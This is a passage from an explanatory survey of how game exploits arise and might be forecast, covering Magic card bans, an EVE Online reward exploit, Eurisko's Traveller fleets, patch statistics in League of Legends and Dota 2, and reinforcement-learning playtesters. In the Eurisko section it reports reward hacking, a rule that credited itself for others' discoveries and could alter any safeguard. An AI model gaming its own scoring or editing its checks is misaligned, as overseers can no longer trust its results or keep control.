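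Stormchaser's Talent also shows how an exploit can develop years after testing ends. The card, released in August 2024, gave decks a fast start, but much of its late-game strength came from combining it with Boomerang Basics, from a set released 15 months later. Standard also now keeps sets for three years, so there are more low-mana spells to combine with it. The original testers could hardly have tested the combination with Boomerang Basics, but the testers of the later set had both cards available.

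In the same announcement, the company banned The Fantasticar from Legacy and restricted it to one copy per deck in Vintage. The artifact, released in June 2026, takes little mana to play and can quickly produce a large advantage. Its designers had considered Legacy and Vintage, but nobody flagged the card for special attention, and it passed the normal review. Players noticed it soon after the preview. In the week before a ban announcement scheduled for 29 June, MTG Rocks described it as "looking fearful in Vintage". The company's own writers also rated the risk in Vintage as high before the card was restricted.

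The company held back because it is reluctant to ban anything in these formats in advance. Many people play them for their very powerful cards, and the formats contain many cards that can stop particular strategies. Those countermeasures failed this time because The Fantasticar appeared in more than a dozen kinds of deck, and no single set of them worked against every kind. The company thinks its stricter new guidelines would probably have caught the card. It may be right, but guidelines written after a mistake will usually catch that mistake, so this is an easier test than catching the next unfamiliar card.

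### EVE Online and the price of a wreck

In May 2012 the developers of EVE Online, a space game with a largely player-run economy, introduced something much closer to an RL reward. CCP's *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the company wanted to encourage combat between players enlisted on opposing sides of a war, so it began awarding them Loyalty Points for kills, in proportion to the value of what they destroyed. The game based that value on each item's average market price. Players could exchange the points for goods and sell the goods for ISK, the main currency.

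Five players exploited this formula. One of them, Aryth (2012), boasted about it on the game's forum in a post titled *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox*. According to Aryth, the group read the formula in a CCP blog post before the update and saw at once that its safeguard, a division by 10,000, was far too weak. They built a large spreadsheet to look for loopholes in the new system and began exploiting it on the day of release.

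Their first method relied on a bug. The game paid for cargo that survived an explosion as well as cargo that didn't, which doubled the reward. The players enlisted spare characters on both sides and shot their own freighters. In Aryth's example, they bought an item called a datacore for 25 points and 25,000 ISK. The game valued it at 317,000 ISK, so destroying it should have earned about 32 points, but the bug raised this to about 63.5. That left a profit of 38.5 points, worth 77,000 ISK at the 2,000 ISK per point that Aryth quotes, for an outlay of 25,000. (Aryth's own figure for the cost of a point, 1,390 ISK, is about twice what these numbers imply, so the details may not be exact.)

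CCP's first patch fixed the doubling bug, but players could still manipulate the average price that determined their reward. The original trade was no longer worthwhile, because at 32 points per datacore the profit was only about seven points, each costing more than 3,500 ISK. The players instead found an item that almost nobody traded, bought it repeatedly at inflated prices until the game's average rose, and then bought and destroyed it in bulk. Aryth puts the new cost at 81 ISK per point. CCP also says that one or two large purchases could move the average for a rarely traded item.

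The two accounts agree on the mechanism and that the five players reported it themselves, after about two weeks of use according to CCP. CCP says that a scheduled job updated the prices, but Aryth insists that staff ran the update by hand. Engadget reported that the players had made five trillion ISK, but Prima Games quotes CCP as saying that it had not verified the figure.

The claim that the group foresaw the exploit before release also rests only on Aryth's account, written afterwards. It is plausible, because the formula was public and the players were ready on the first day. CCP had some warning too, since a few players had found a way in 2009 to inflate Loyalty Point rewards from the same part of the game, according to Engadget.

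CCP Navigator (2012) announced a price adjustment on 21 June, the day of Aryth's post, in *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points*. A week later, Ten Ton Hammer's *CCP Responds to EVE's Faction Warfare Exploit* (2012) reported the results of the investigation. CCP confiscated the players' gains and returned the ISK they had put in. It praised their ingenuity but ruled that a way of printing points was an exploit. It also objected that they had reported the problem only after using it.

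### Eurisko, documents and legend

In the oldest case, the optimizer was a program. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in many fields. In July 1981 he entered it in a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame set in the science-fiction world of Traveller. Entrants designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, and the designs largely decided the battles. Eurisko's fleet won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

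Lenat's 1983 paper describes how he typed 146 concepts from the rules into Eurisko, along with a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the fleets, simulated battles between them and compared each winner with the loser. It wrote several design rules that could explain the difference and tested them in further battles. Its designs shifted towards more and smaller ships with heavier armour. Each morning Lenat read the night's results, deleted rules he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and Eurisko with about 40%.

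The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 large ships, each built around one enormous gun that could sink at most one target at a time. Eurisko typically led by 81 ships to 15 after the first exchange of fire, 70 to 11 after the second, and 46 to 1 after the fourth. Most opponents saw that they would lose and resigned early.

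According to Lenat, the game's designers had tried to forecast the best fleet with a detailed mathematical model, which convinced them that about 20 huge ships was optimal. Most entrants brought something similar. But the runner-up's fleet was much like Eurisko's, though less extreme, so at least one other entrant found roughly the same exploit. Retellings that present the exploit as something only a machine could have found leave out the runner-up.

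Another exploit emerged by accident in the simulations, when a tiny, agile lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it. Under the rules, a losing side could leave such a boat in the front line, withdraw everything else for repairs and start the battle again, as often as it liked. Eurisko's fleet never used this tactic in the tournament, but in the final Lenat explained it to his opponent, who made some calculations and surrendered.

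The organisers' response survives in a draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982). It proposes to abolish repairs, give every ship some chance of being hit, limit the supply of missiles (which had weighed nothing and never run out) and make the big guns harder to knock out. Some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. Housman also complains about designers who bought a single battery of many weapons just to absorb damage, a trick that Lenat describes in Eurisko's ships. Housman reports that the changes were very popular in consolation rounds. The final rules may have differed from the draft.

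Lenat confirms that the new rules prohibited repairs and made large guns much cheaper. Eurisko kept its general rules of thumb, such as choosing a nearly extreme value for most settings, and used them to design a fleet that was mostly very fast and had no armour. The new rules closed the 1981 exploits and, in Lenat's words, opened up "a different collection of rule synergies".

The records for 1981 are good. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) reproduces the full list of 96 ships. The list supports Lenat's description, although it contains seven of the small defensive ships and his paper mentions only one. *Note to Self* also reports that there were three tournaments that year, with three different winners and no play-off, which qualifies the claim that Eurisko became the top player in the United States.

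The records for 1982 are much thinner. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, Pete said he had looked for that year's fleet and the tournament rules some 35 years later and found neither. In one popular story, the program sank its own damaged ships to keep the fleet fast. A player in the discussion objected that the published rules did not provide for this, and others guessed that a referee had allowed it at the tournament.

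Two more details come only from Lenat. He told the journalist George Johnson (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984) that the organisers published the final rules only about a week before the 1982 event, and that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again. The final text may have come late, but Lenat probably knew what it would contain. The surviving copy of Housman's draft dates from 4 February 1982, five months before the event, and its file name includes "AM", the name of Lenat's previous program, and "DBL", his initials.

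A commenter called jonoff noticed that in a 2009 article Lenat describes ships with no defence, which contradicts the armoured fleet in Johnson's article. The paper and the ship list both support Johnson's description, so Lenat may have mixed up the two years. Outsiders could not rerun the program to check because, according to LessWrong, nobody released its code until Lenat's death in 2023.

Eurisko also exploited its own scoring system, a behavior now called reward hacking. The program rated its rules by how much they contributed, and one new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat was excited until he found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Rules could modify any part of the program, including any safeguard he might add, so he had to move a small part of the code to where rules could not modify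 it.

### Missed, underrated or accepted

The table gives the time from release, or from first tournament use in the case of Traveller, to the ban or fix.

| Exploit | Release or first use | Ban or fix | Time | What the designers knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller: armoured fleet and repairs | July 1981 | New rules for July 1982 | Up to a year | Missed; their model favoured large ships |
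| EVE Online: rewards for kills | 22 May 2012 | 21 June 2012 | 30 days | Apparently missed |
| Oko | 4 October 2019 | 18 November 2019 (Standard) | 45 days | Seen and underrated |
| Nadu | 14 June 2024 | 26 August 2024 (Modern) | 73 days | Missed |
| Stormchaser's Talent | 2 August 2024 | 10 August 2026 (Standard) | 738 days | No account of testing |
| Badgermole Cub | 21 November 2025 | 10 August 2026 (Standard) | 262 days | No account of testing; strength known after release |
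| Gran-Gran | 21 November 2025 | 10 August 2026 (Standard) | 262 days | No account of testing |
| The Fantasticar | 26 June 2026 | 10 August 2026 (Legacy; restricted in Vintage) | 45 days | Missed in design; risk accepted after preview |

A long gap doesn't always mean a slow response. Stormchaser's Talent was legal for two years, but the cards that made it a problem did not yet exist for much of that time. Magic's bans also follow an announcement schedule, whereas CCP could change its prices overnight.

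"Missed" here means missed by the people who designed or reviewed the rules. Players identified Nadu's combination and The Fantasticar's strength before release, and Aryth's group claims to have done the same for the EVE formula. In those cases the published text contained enough information for a forecast, and the designers' main problem was that people who could make one had not seen the text in time. Ban announcements don't show how often such forecasts are wrong.

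These accounts probably make the risks that designers knowingly accept look worse than they are, because designers seldom need to explain the ones that turn out well. The lead designer of Modern Horizons 3 says the team released Ugin's Labyrinth and Chthonian Nightmare "with eyes wide open", aware that they could go wrong. More than two years later, Ugin's Labyrinth was still legal in Modern. Klomparens and Klomparens print a tournament deck containing four copies, and expected it to become a healthy part of the format.

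These accounts all come from people with something to gain. Wizards of the Coast wants players to trust its next set, Aryth was showing off, and Lenat was promoting his research. They also wrote after the event, when it was obvious which warning had mattered. A designer who remembers feeling uneasy about Nadu may have felt the same about 20 other cards and forgotten.

Because the accounts cover mainly failures, they can't establish what causes exploits. Oko and Nadu both went through late redesigns, but this could be a coincidence. If designers changed half of all cards late and these changes made no difference to the risk, two banned cards chosen at random would both have late changes a quarter of the time. Testing whether late changes lead to more exploits would require the number of cards that changed late and caused no trouble, which neither Hawley nor the two designers who wrote about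 Nadu give.

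## What statistics on patch histories show

Designers explain only a few of their changes at length, mostly ones that went wrong. Patch notes list the routine changes too, and the match records of online games show what people played before and after each patch. Most research that combines these two sources is about League of Legends, a rival of Dota 2 in which each player controls one character, called a champion.

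### Riot nerfs what players already favour

For *Nerfs, Buffs and Bugs* (2016), Kica, La Manna and colleagues collected 164 League of Legends patches, which made more than 7,700 changes, and the results of over 465,000 ranked games. Most champions won between 45 and 55 percent of their games. Fewer had extreme win rates than a normal distribution would predict, and the researchers think this is probably because of patching. The changes tended to raise the win rates of weak champions and lower those of strong ones.

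Some of that movement would happen without patches. If a champion's true win rate is 50 percent, about three in ten samples of 700 games will show a rate below 48 or above 52 percent, and the next sample will usually be closer to 50. A developer who buffs the champions that look weakest will therefore buff some that were only unlucky, and those will appear to improve even if the patch has no effect.

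*When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (Kwak, 2026) examines the ten annual championships from 2016 to 2025 and 40 patches that led up to them. Kwak ranked champions by the share of games in which either team picked or banned them during the 100 days before each championship. Riot Games, the developer, nerfed 52 percent of the most contested tenth and buffed 1 percent. It nerfed 6 percent of the least contested eight-tenths and buffed 23 percent. Riot's published balance criteria call for roughly this pattern.

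Anyone with the pick and ban figures could have predicted many of the nerfs, but it would have been much harder to predict which patch would include them, because any single patch nerfed only 8.7 percent of the most contested tenth.

Kwak also tried to forecast which teams the late patches would hurt, as measured by net exposure. This is the number of buffs minus nerfs to the champions a team had been playing, counting only patches it had not yet played in official matches. A simple model predicted net exposure from how many different champions a team's players used and how much the team relied on champions that other teams also picked or banned. For each of the ten years, Kwak fitted the model on the other nine and used it to rank that year's teams. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relationship. The model failed in 2020, with a correlation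 of −0.31. That year Riot nerfed only 13 percent of the most contested champions, compared with 35 to 79 percent in other years. Because the fitting years could include later ones, a forecaster at the time would have had less data.

These are forecasts of how a designer will respond to a metagame that already exists. Riot Games explains in *Life of a Patch* that it leaves simple numerical buffs and nerfs until the end of each patch cycle, and that it plans using data from players of all skill levels and from professional play. Cook and colleagues suggested that a program might predict patches from earlier ones, because designers often nerf or buff a character several times in a row until they get the effect they want. Such a program could predict patches very accurately without ever identifying an exploit before players did.

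### What the wording of a change reveals

Kwak measured what each patch did by having agents running Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the patch notes for 1,090 champion changes. The agents coded each change as a buff, a nerf or something else, such as a bug fix, and rated the size of each buff or nerf from 1 to 3. Their instructions were to use only the text and not to look up match results.

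The agents classified changes well as buffs, nerfs or neither. They agreed with Kwak's coding on 89 percent of a sample of 120 changes. In another 450 cases, where the numbers in the game's files had all moved one way, the agents' codes matched that direction 95 percent of the time.

Predicting how players would respond was harder. Compared with earlier regional games, buffed champions gained an average of 7.8 percentage points in presence at the championship, and nerfed champions lost an average of 12.6. But across 504 cases, the correlation between the coded change and the shift in presence was only 0.42, so the codes accounted for about 18 percent of the variation (0.42 squared). Much of that 18 percent probably comes from the difference between buffs and nerfs. If so, the codes are even less useful for predicting which of two nerfed champions will lose more presence.

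Even 18 percent may be too high. Riot nerfs the most contested champions, which have the most room to fall, and the championship brings together teams that did not play each other in the regional leagues. Players also react to the patch notes themselves. In Zhang and Keegan's survey of Dota 2 players, 84 percent of respondents said they were more likely to ban a character after a buff. Since presence counts bans, a champion's presence can rise even if the buff did not make it strong.

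For changes to items and general systems, independent coders agreed on the direction in only 52 to 71 percent of cases. Many champions can use the same item, so a coder has to work out which of them gain. If each change has one correct code, two coders who disagree cannot both be right, so their average accuracy is at most 76 percent at 52 percent agreement and about 86 percent at 71 percent agreement. It could be much lower, because coders can also agree on a wrong code. Kwak left these changes out of the exposure measure.

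A forecaster can usually tell from a rule's text alone whether the changed element got stronger. But the effect on play depends on everything that interacts with that element, which the text may not mention. Nadu's final wording did not name Shuko, the card that made Nadu an exploit. Kica and colleagues found that counting the changes to a champion doesn't always predict what happens to its win rate. The journal version of that work, *On the Impact of Software Patching on Gameplay* (Claypool, Kica and colleagues, 2017), concludes that the effects "are not straightforward" and that understanding them requires interpreting the patch text.

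Opponents also respond to buffs by banning the buffed champions. Kwak looked at the third of teams whose regular champions had received the most buffs. Their opponents banned those buffed champions 0.22 times per game, compared with an expected 0.10 based on how often other teams at the same championship faced such bans. A team may therefore never get to use a buff that looked promising in the patch notes.

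### Champions that nobody changed

He, Burghardt and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game*, looked for these indirect effects in 437,000 League of Legends matches, played between 2014 and 2016 across 62 versions of the game. They wanted to know how much a patch changed the result for a particular kind of team:

τ(x) = E[Y(new) − Y(old) | X = x]

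Here Y is the match result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), x describes the team, and E means the average. If teams with a certain champion won 50 percent of matches before a patch and 55 percent after it, the estimate for those teams is 0.05, or five percentage points.

There are too many kinds of team to check each one, so the researchers used causal trees. An ordinary decision tree splits cases with yes-or-no questions to predict an outcome. A causal tree instead uses the questions to separate cases in which the patch had different effects. The first question might be whether a team includes the champion Lucian, and another question then splits each of the two groups. Splitting continues until the groups become too small or no further question makes a statistically significant difference. Each final group has its own estimate of the patch's effect.

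Patch 4.12 gave Lucian a strong buff, and the win rate of teams with Lucian then rose by about five percentage points. Teams with both Lucian and Nami gained much more, although the patch had not changed Nami. The paper reports their gain as 18 points in one place and, for those without the champion Rengar, as 23 points in another. Across all teams with Nami, the gain was only 4.2 points and could easily have been chance. The win rate of teams with both Lucian and Rengar fell by 12.6 points, perhaps because a bug fix in the same patch had weakened Rengar, but this change was not statistically significant either.

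In patch 6.4, Riot buffed Jhin and nerfed Fiora, yet the win rate of teams with both was 23 percentage points higher. For patch 4.20, the tree's first split was on Jinx, a champion the patch had not changed. The win rate of teams with Jinx and at least one "fighter" champion rose by 6.4 percentage points.

Rivalry between champions has similar effects. Lucian and Vayne usually play the same position, so they often face each other. Over the 62 versions, their win rates tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.46. When Riot buffed Vayne in patch 4.13, Lucian's win rate dipped slightly.

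The individual figures are uncertain. The data contain about 7,000 matches per version, or 14,000 teams. About 3 percent of players choose Thresh, the most popular champion. If two champions were that popular and players chose them independently, they would appear together on roughly 300 teams per version. The margin of error on a before-and-after difference would then be about eight points, and wider for less popular pairs. With more than 130 champions to test, a 5 percent significance threshold would also produce six or seven false positives per patch if nothing had changed. He and colleagues reduce the risk of false positives by holding back some matches for validation. The general finding that patches affect unchanged champions is more certain than any single figure.

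Zhang and Keegan report the same thing in Dota 2, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. They studied 532 million matches around 11 patches and scored each patch for severity, weighting its changes by how much players said each type mattered. The most severe patch, 6.86, made 212 changes to characters, items, the map and more. The mildest, 6.88, made 82 changes, all to characters or items. Players' character choices shifted much more after 6.86 than after 6.88. The characters Zeus and Sniper became more popular after 6.86. Zhang and Keegan describe both as unpatched, but one paragraph earlier they attribute the rise in popularity to buffs or reworked abilities.

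The abstract also reports a correlation between severity and the size of the change in behaviour. With only 11 patches, however, none of the four correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.54 (p = 0.083).

Another of their measurements is more useful for forecasting. They compared the characters people picked just before and just after each patch with those they picked 30 days later. After four of the 11 patches, including 6.86, picks on the day after release were further from the later picks than those on the day before release had been, though in one case only barely. In those cases, a forecaster would have predicted the later picks better by assuming no change than by relying on the first day's picks. The first reaction is also misleading in the game with the weakened rock, where players drop rock at first and later return to it.

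### Cause without an unpatched copy

None of these researchers could run the old and new versions side by side and assign players to them at random, as a proper experiment would. He et al. treat the matches before a patch as the control group and those after it as the treated group, but concede that they cannot guarantee random selection. If many people try Lucian for the first time because of a buff, their inexperience could hide part of its effect. A patch also makes dozens of changes at once, and other events can look like patch effects. Zhang and Keegan saw one sudden shift in picks 20 days before a patch, possibly because of a tournament, and another that they attribute to a probable server failure.

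Patches can have a large effect on what people play without a detectable effect on who wins. Kwak estimates that, in 1,097 championship games, a one-standard-deviation advantage in net exposure corresponded to an increase of 1.3 percentage points in win probability, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 3.7. With a sample of that size, only effects of about 3.4 points or more would usually be detectable, so the late patches may have made a modest difference or none.

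Professional leagues offer a partial substitute for an unpatched copy of the game. Kwak notes that official matches often use an older version after a newer one is out, and that teams from different regions have often played different versions before they meet. Researchers could compare leagues that are on different patches in the same week, which would control for events that affect everybody at once. However, the leagues differ in skill and style, and teams on the old version may already be practising on the new one.

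### Models tested on rules they had not seen

A forecaster can predict a shift without knowing its cause, so these records can also be used to test a model on patches or cards left out of its training. Models of League of Legends often aren't tested this way. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) describes a forecaster whose design choices all depend on how well it predicts held-out games, but the forecaster has no term for the effect of each patch. *Robust Player-Conditional Champion Ranking for League of Legends* (2026), which presents a method for recommending champions to players, notes that champion strength changes across patches and advises either evaluating within a limited range of patches or weighting the data to account for patch changes.

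Such models can still predict winners well. Kwak's rating system ignores what patches change, yet it picks the winner in 69 percent of championship games. Predictions based only on the two teams' leagues are right in 68 percent. This accuracy is not evidence that a model can foresee the effects of a rule change.

New sets of Magic cards are a harder test, because hundreds of cards arrive at once. In a draft, players build their decks by taking one card at a time from packs passed around the table. Rigaux and Kashima (2026), in *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic: the Gathering"*, trained a model on drafts from 11 sets and used it to rank decks from a twelfth, Foundations, by win rate. Using only the cards' printed information, the model achieved a rank correlation of 0.088 with the actual results. The correlation rose to 0.164 after further training on the set's first four days of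 play.

Both numbers are small partly because luck limits what any model could achieve. A deck's run ends after seven wins or three losses, and the researchers estimate that even perfect knowledge of the deck's strength would give a correlation of only about 0.23. Using the text alone, the model reached about two-fifths of that maximum, and with four days of play data it reached about seven-tenths. Four days is quick for a designer planning a patch, but an exploit may already have spread by then. The test covers only one unseen set, Foundations, and four of the training sets came out after it, so the model had information that was unavailable when Foundations was released.

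*DraftFM* (Ward, 2026) predicts which cards players will take, not how well their decks will do. Ward trained a model on 149 million picks from 29 sets, giving it only public information about each card, and tested it on three sets left out of the training data. Its predictions matched the players' picks 50.8, 60.4 and 56.7 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for models trained on picks from the same set. The 56.7 percent result is the closest to a real forecast because that set came out after all the training sets, but Ward used all three test sets to choose the model's size. Picks by experienced players with high win rates were harder to predict, especially at the start of a draft. A model trained to imitate players is also likely to miss whatever they overlook.

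### A dataset that could test forecasts

Ward's paper also contains a forecast for a set based on The Hobbit. On 9 August 2026, about 36 hours before the set was due on MTG Arena, Ward published a ranking of all its cards, with digital fingerprints that would expose any later edit. Ward also collected early grades from six expert reviewers, committed in advance to a method for scoring all the forecasts against data from real drafts, and promised to publish the comparison whatever it showed. Any two reviewers gave the same grade to less than a third of the cards they both covered.

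The same procedure could test forecasts of exploits, if forecasters recorded the following before each release:

- the exact rules they had seen, and when
- for every card or character, including unchanged ones, the probability that it will pass a stated threshold by a stated date, such as winning 57 percent of matches while appearing in a tenth of decks
- separately, the probability that the designer will ban or nerf it
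- the combination or tactic they suspect, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as foresight

Someone would then check the match records on several fixed dates, since the first day can mislead.

If a tester warns about a card and the designer fixes it, no exploit appears and the tester seems to have been wrong. Magic's designers can no longer change a card's text during the six months of production and distribution, so they could avoid this problem by sealing their forecasts at the start of that period and scoring them after release. Developers of online games can change numbers until the last moment, so they would have to record each forecast and any change they made because of it.

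The scoring should reward honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. In the earlier example, three of 250 cards are exploits. A forecaster who gives every card the base rate of 1.2 percent scores 0.0119. A tester who gives ten suspects 20 percent each and the other 240 cards 0.4 percent each scores 0.0104 if two of the three exploits are among the suspects, which is about 12 percent better. Because exploits are rare, both scores would look excellent without the base-rate score for comparison.

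Forecasters should also have to beat two simple methods. One is the naive baseline, which assumes that only the altered element changes. The other predicts nerfs for whatever is already most popular, and it would have done well on Kwak's data.

A single set would reveal little about a forecaster's accuracy. If each set has three exploits, a forecaster who catches half of all exploits on average will catch all three or none in one set out of four. After 16 sets and 48 exploits, the margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points. Ward's data include 32 draft sets from just over five years, so at that rate 16 sets would take more than two and a half years.

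Old patches are hard to use for testing a language model's forecasts, because the model may have read about what happened. Ward describes an earlier test in which GPT-4o matched 43 percent of human draft picks, but the set had come out years before the model's training ended. Kwak likewise concedes that the agents that coded the patch notes may have known some esports history from their training. A reliable test needs patches or sets released after the model's training ended, and predictions sealed beforehand.

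## Experiments with agents that search a game for exploits

Match records can show how people exploit a game only after it is released. Before release, a studio can train agents to play the game and watch how they win. These agents, like the one in CoastRunners, may do things that a human tester would never consider.

An RL playtester needs information about the game, a set of permitted actions and a reward. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example from EA, in which agents must reach goals on a small map. At each step, the agent receives a list of numbers, including its speed, its position relative to the goal and what lies in 12 directions around it. It can then move, turn, sidestep or jump, as a player could with a game controller. It earns a small reward for getting closer to the goal and loses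 the same amount for moving away.

The researchers deliberately left one wall without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. EA's usual scripted bots never walked through it, because they followed a ready-made map of walking routes. The RL agents wandered widely at first, but by the end of training they walked straight through the wall. The setup carried out about 30,000 actions a second, which the researchers equate to 3,000 human players.

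Designers can view the results as heat maps of where the agents went, which make it easy to spot many agents passing through a solid wall. This was even easier in this experiment because the researchers had made the hole in the wall themselves.

EA's agents usually read numbers from the game's software instead of looking at the screen. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) explains that the artwork can change overnight during development, so an agent that had learned from images might need retraining. Drawing every frame also slows training. The agents get only information a human player could get, because they are supposed to stand in for players.

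### Earlier agents, from The Sims to Battlefield

One of the most useful finds came from an agent that did no learning. In *Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents*, de Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues (2018) applied A* search to The Sims Mobile, a game about everyday life. A* search looks ahead through possible sequences of actions for the shortest route to a goal. The game ran no faster than a person could tap, so they rebuilt the relevant rules as a separate program that could carry out about a thousand actions a second.

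The designers wanted to know how many actions a character needed to advance in each career. The agent usually completed the events that make up a career, but in one barista event it took only a few actions, let the time run out and collected the reward for the lowest level. The second level required at least twice as many actions but gave the same reward. The designers traced this to a mistake in the game's settings and fixed it.

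Nobody had planted that mistake, and the designers agreed that it was one. So the agent found a real exploit before the game's release, though a small one, and it is unknown whether players would have noticed it.

The hide-and-seek agents of Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) also exploited the physics engine of their simulated world. Bergdahl and colleagues cite this as one of many cases in which RL agents have found mechanics that nobody intended.

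An agent that earns rewards for reaching a goal has no reason to explore the rest of the map once it knows a good route. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore rewarded 320 agents for going where few agents had been before. If agents had visited a spot N times, the reward for reaching it was:

R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

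A spot that agents had visited 250 times was worth 0.25 points, and after 500 visits it was worth nothing. Positions within five metres of each other counted as the same spot. In 24 hours, the agents covered about 90 percent of a map measuring 500 by 500 metres, including areas reachable only by a series of jumps and climbs. Agents that moved at random reached only the parts that were easy to get to.

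The researchers had planted bugs in this map too, but the agents also found faults that nobody had planted. At one corner, for instance, the slope of the walls let them climb onto a platform that players were supposed to reach by elevator. The software could flag some faults of this kind automatically by recording routes that crossed boundaries, which designers had marked in advance around areas that players should not enter or leave. It is much harder to specify in advance which ways of scoring should be forbidden.

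Using such agents on a large commercial game is harder than running them on a test map. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) report in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* that Battlefield V, a shooter, had 601 features to test, which would have taken people about 300 working years. For its successor, Battlefield 2042, they trained agents to fly helicopters to every part of the map, because scripted bots struggled with the controls. They could run 250 agents at once in that game, but only seven in the single-player game Dead Space. When they tried to speed up the simulation, parked helicopters fell through the ground.

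The games also kept changing during development, so the agents would almost certainly need retraining. Gillberg and colleagues advise studios to keep their scripted bots and use RL only where scripting fails. They do not say how many bugs or exploits the agents found. Such counts are rare in this research and tend to be small. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) credits Wuji, an RL-based tester for combat games, with three newly confirmed bugs in two commercial games.

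### Scoring against the goalie in NHL 26

Human testers at EA spend hours looking for tricks that beat the computer goalie in the company's ice hockey games, and they have to repeat the search whenever developers change the goalie. In July 2026, Fuchs and colleagues described how they automated part of this search on a development build of NHL 26.

Their agent controls a lone forward who starts near the centre line and faces only the goalie. It receives the relative position, speed and orientation of the puck, net and goalie, and its own last eight actions. Like a human player, it has two sticks for skating and handling the hockey stick, and five buttons for feints. The team let it act only on every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements to keep it from relying on superhuman reflexes. It earns a reward for each goal, plus extra rewards for moving the puck towards the net and for taking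 shots that the game rates as promising.

Of the 20 agents the team first trained with ordinary RL, nine learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal and 11 learned a backhand from the right. To find a third shot, the developers would have had to fix the goalie's weakness against both shots or, if they considered them legitimate, write a reward that excluded them.

Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID) excludes them automatically:

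1. Train an agent in the ordinary way until it scores on 90 percent of its attempts, or until 50,000 training steps bring no improvement.
2. Have the best version of the agent score 100 goals. Record the average position of the shots and the most common type of shot, which together define the strategy.
3. Add the strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10 percent of its attempts.
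4. Train a new agent from scratch, but give it no reward for strategies similar to any on the list. Then return to step 2.

Two strategies are similar if they use the same type of shot from positions no more than two metres apart. A strategy z is therefore new if, for every strategy z′ on the list:

type(z) ≠ type(z′) or distance(z, z′) > 2 m

If the list contains a backhand, another backhand from 1.5 metres away earns nothing, but a wrist shot from the same spot earns the full reward. The team chose this rule after talking to the game's developers. Testers can widen the radius without knowing RL, and before training begins they can add strategies to the list, such as normal ways of scoring or exploits the studio already knows about.

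RAID trains one agent at a time so that the list, and therefore the reward, stays fixed while each agent learns. Some earlier methods trained several agents together and rewarded them for behaving differently, but the measure of difference kept shifting as they learned, which could make training unstable. RAID's disadvantage is that its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies wanted.

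The team ran RAID twice on a single PC, training ten agents in 14 hours and 30 agents in 48 hours. In the longer run, the first ten agents all passed the 10 percent threshold, but 11 of the next 20 failed, leaving 19 strategies. Only three of the last 11 agents found a usable strategy, so the team stopped. Some strategies differed in more than the final shot. For example, two agents shot from almost the same place but skated to it from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

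The rule can also miss a strategy because it records an average position. One agent shot from either of two places, depending on where it started. It took about a third of its shots from outside the two-metre circle around the average, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots. In the worst case, an agent would alternate between two spots more than four metres apart. Neither spot would be inside the circle around their midpoint, so the next agent could learn the same behaviour.

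The team showed the results of its first run to the developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The agents could still find these exploits because the build was out of date.

### What the six matches measure

Nobody had described the six exploits to the agents, so the overlap with the human testers' finds is good evidence that RL can find the kinds of exploits that people find. But it measures how well RAID recovers known exploits, not how well it forecasts new ones, and Fuchs and colleagues report no exploit that was new to the testers. They do not say how many exploits the testers had found in total, so the six could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. They also do not say how many of the other strategies were just good hockey. Without those numbers, nobody can count RAID's misses or false alarms.

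A studio could use RAID to make a real forecast. It would put every known exploit on the list before training, ask the designers which of the remaining strategies they objected to, and seal the answers. It would then leave a random half of those exploits unfixed at release and count how many of them players used. Few studios would knowingly release exploits, but they could run this test with minor ones.

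Any such test needs the designers' judgement, because RAID looks only for effective ways to score. The difficulty of defining exploits in advance also affected the search. The software originally recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it missed strategies that scored without a shot and could not steer later agents away from them. The team had to extend its definition to include the last position of the puck before the goal.

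RAID is also poor at checking whether a fix has worked. Each of the two runs found at least one strategy that the other missed, although the goalie had not changed. So if an exploit disappears from the results after a fix, the agents may just have found other shots. Suppose a run has a 70 percent chance of finding a certain exploit while it still exists. After a failed fix, a single run would miss it 30 percent of the time. Four runs would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time, but at 14 hours each they would take more than two days.

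Rerunning the original agent doesn't reliably show whether a change to the goalie has removed an exploit. RL agents adapt so closely to the goalie they trained against that a slight change in its behaviour can make them fail, even if a person could still use the exploit. Testers therefore have to copy the agent's trick by hand to see whether it still works.

### Language models as playtesters

A tester built on a language model can describe in writing the expected result, the actual result and why the difference might be a fault, whereas an RL agent can't explain what is wrong with the way it scored. The language-model tester also needs no training on the game, so it is easier to use while the game is changing.

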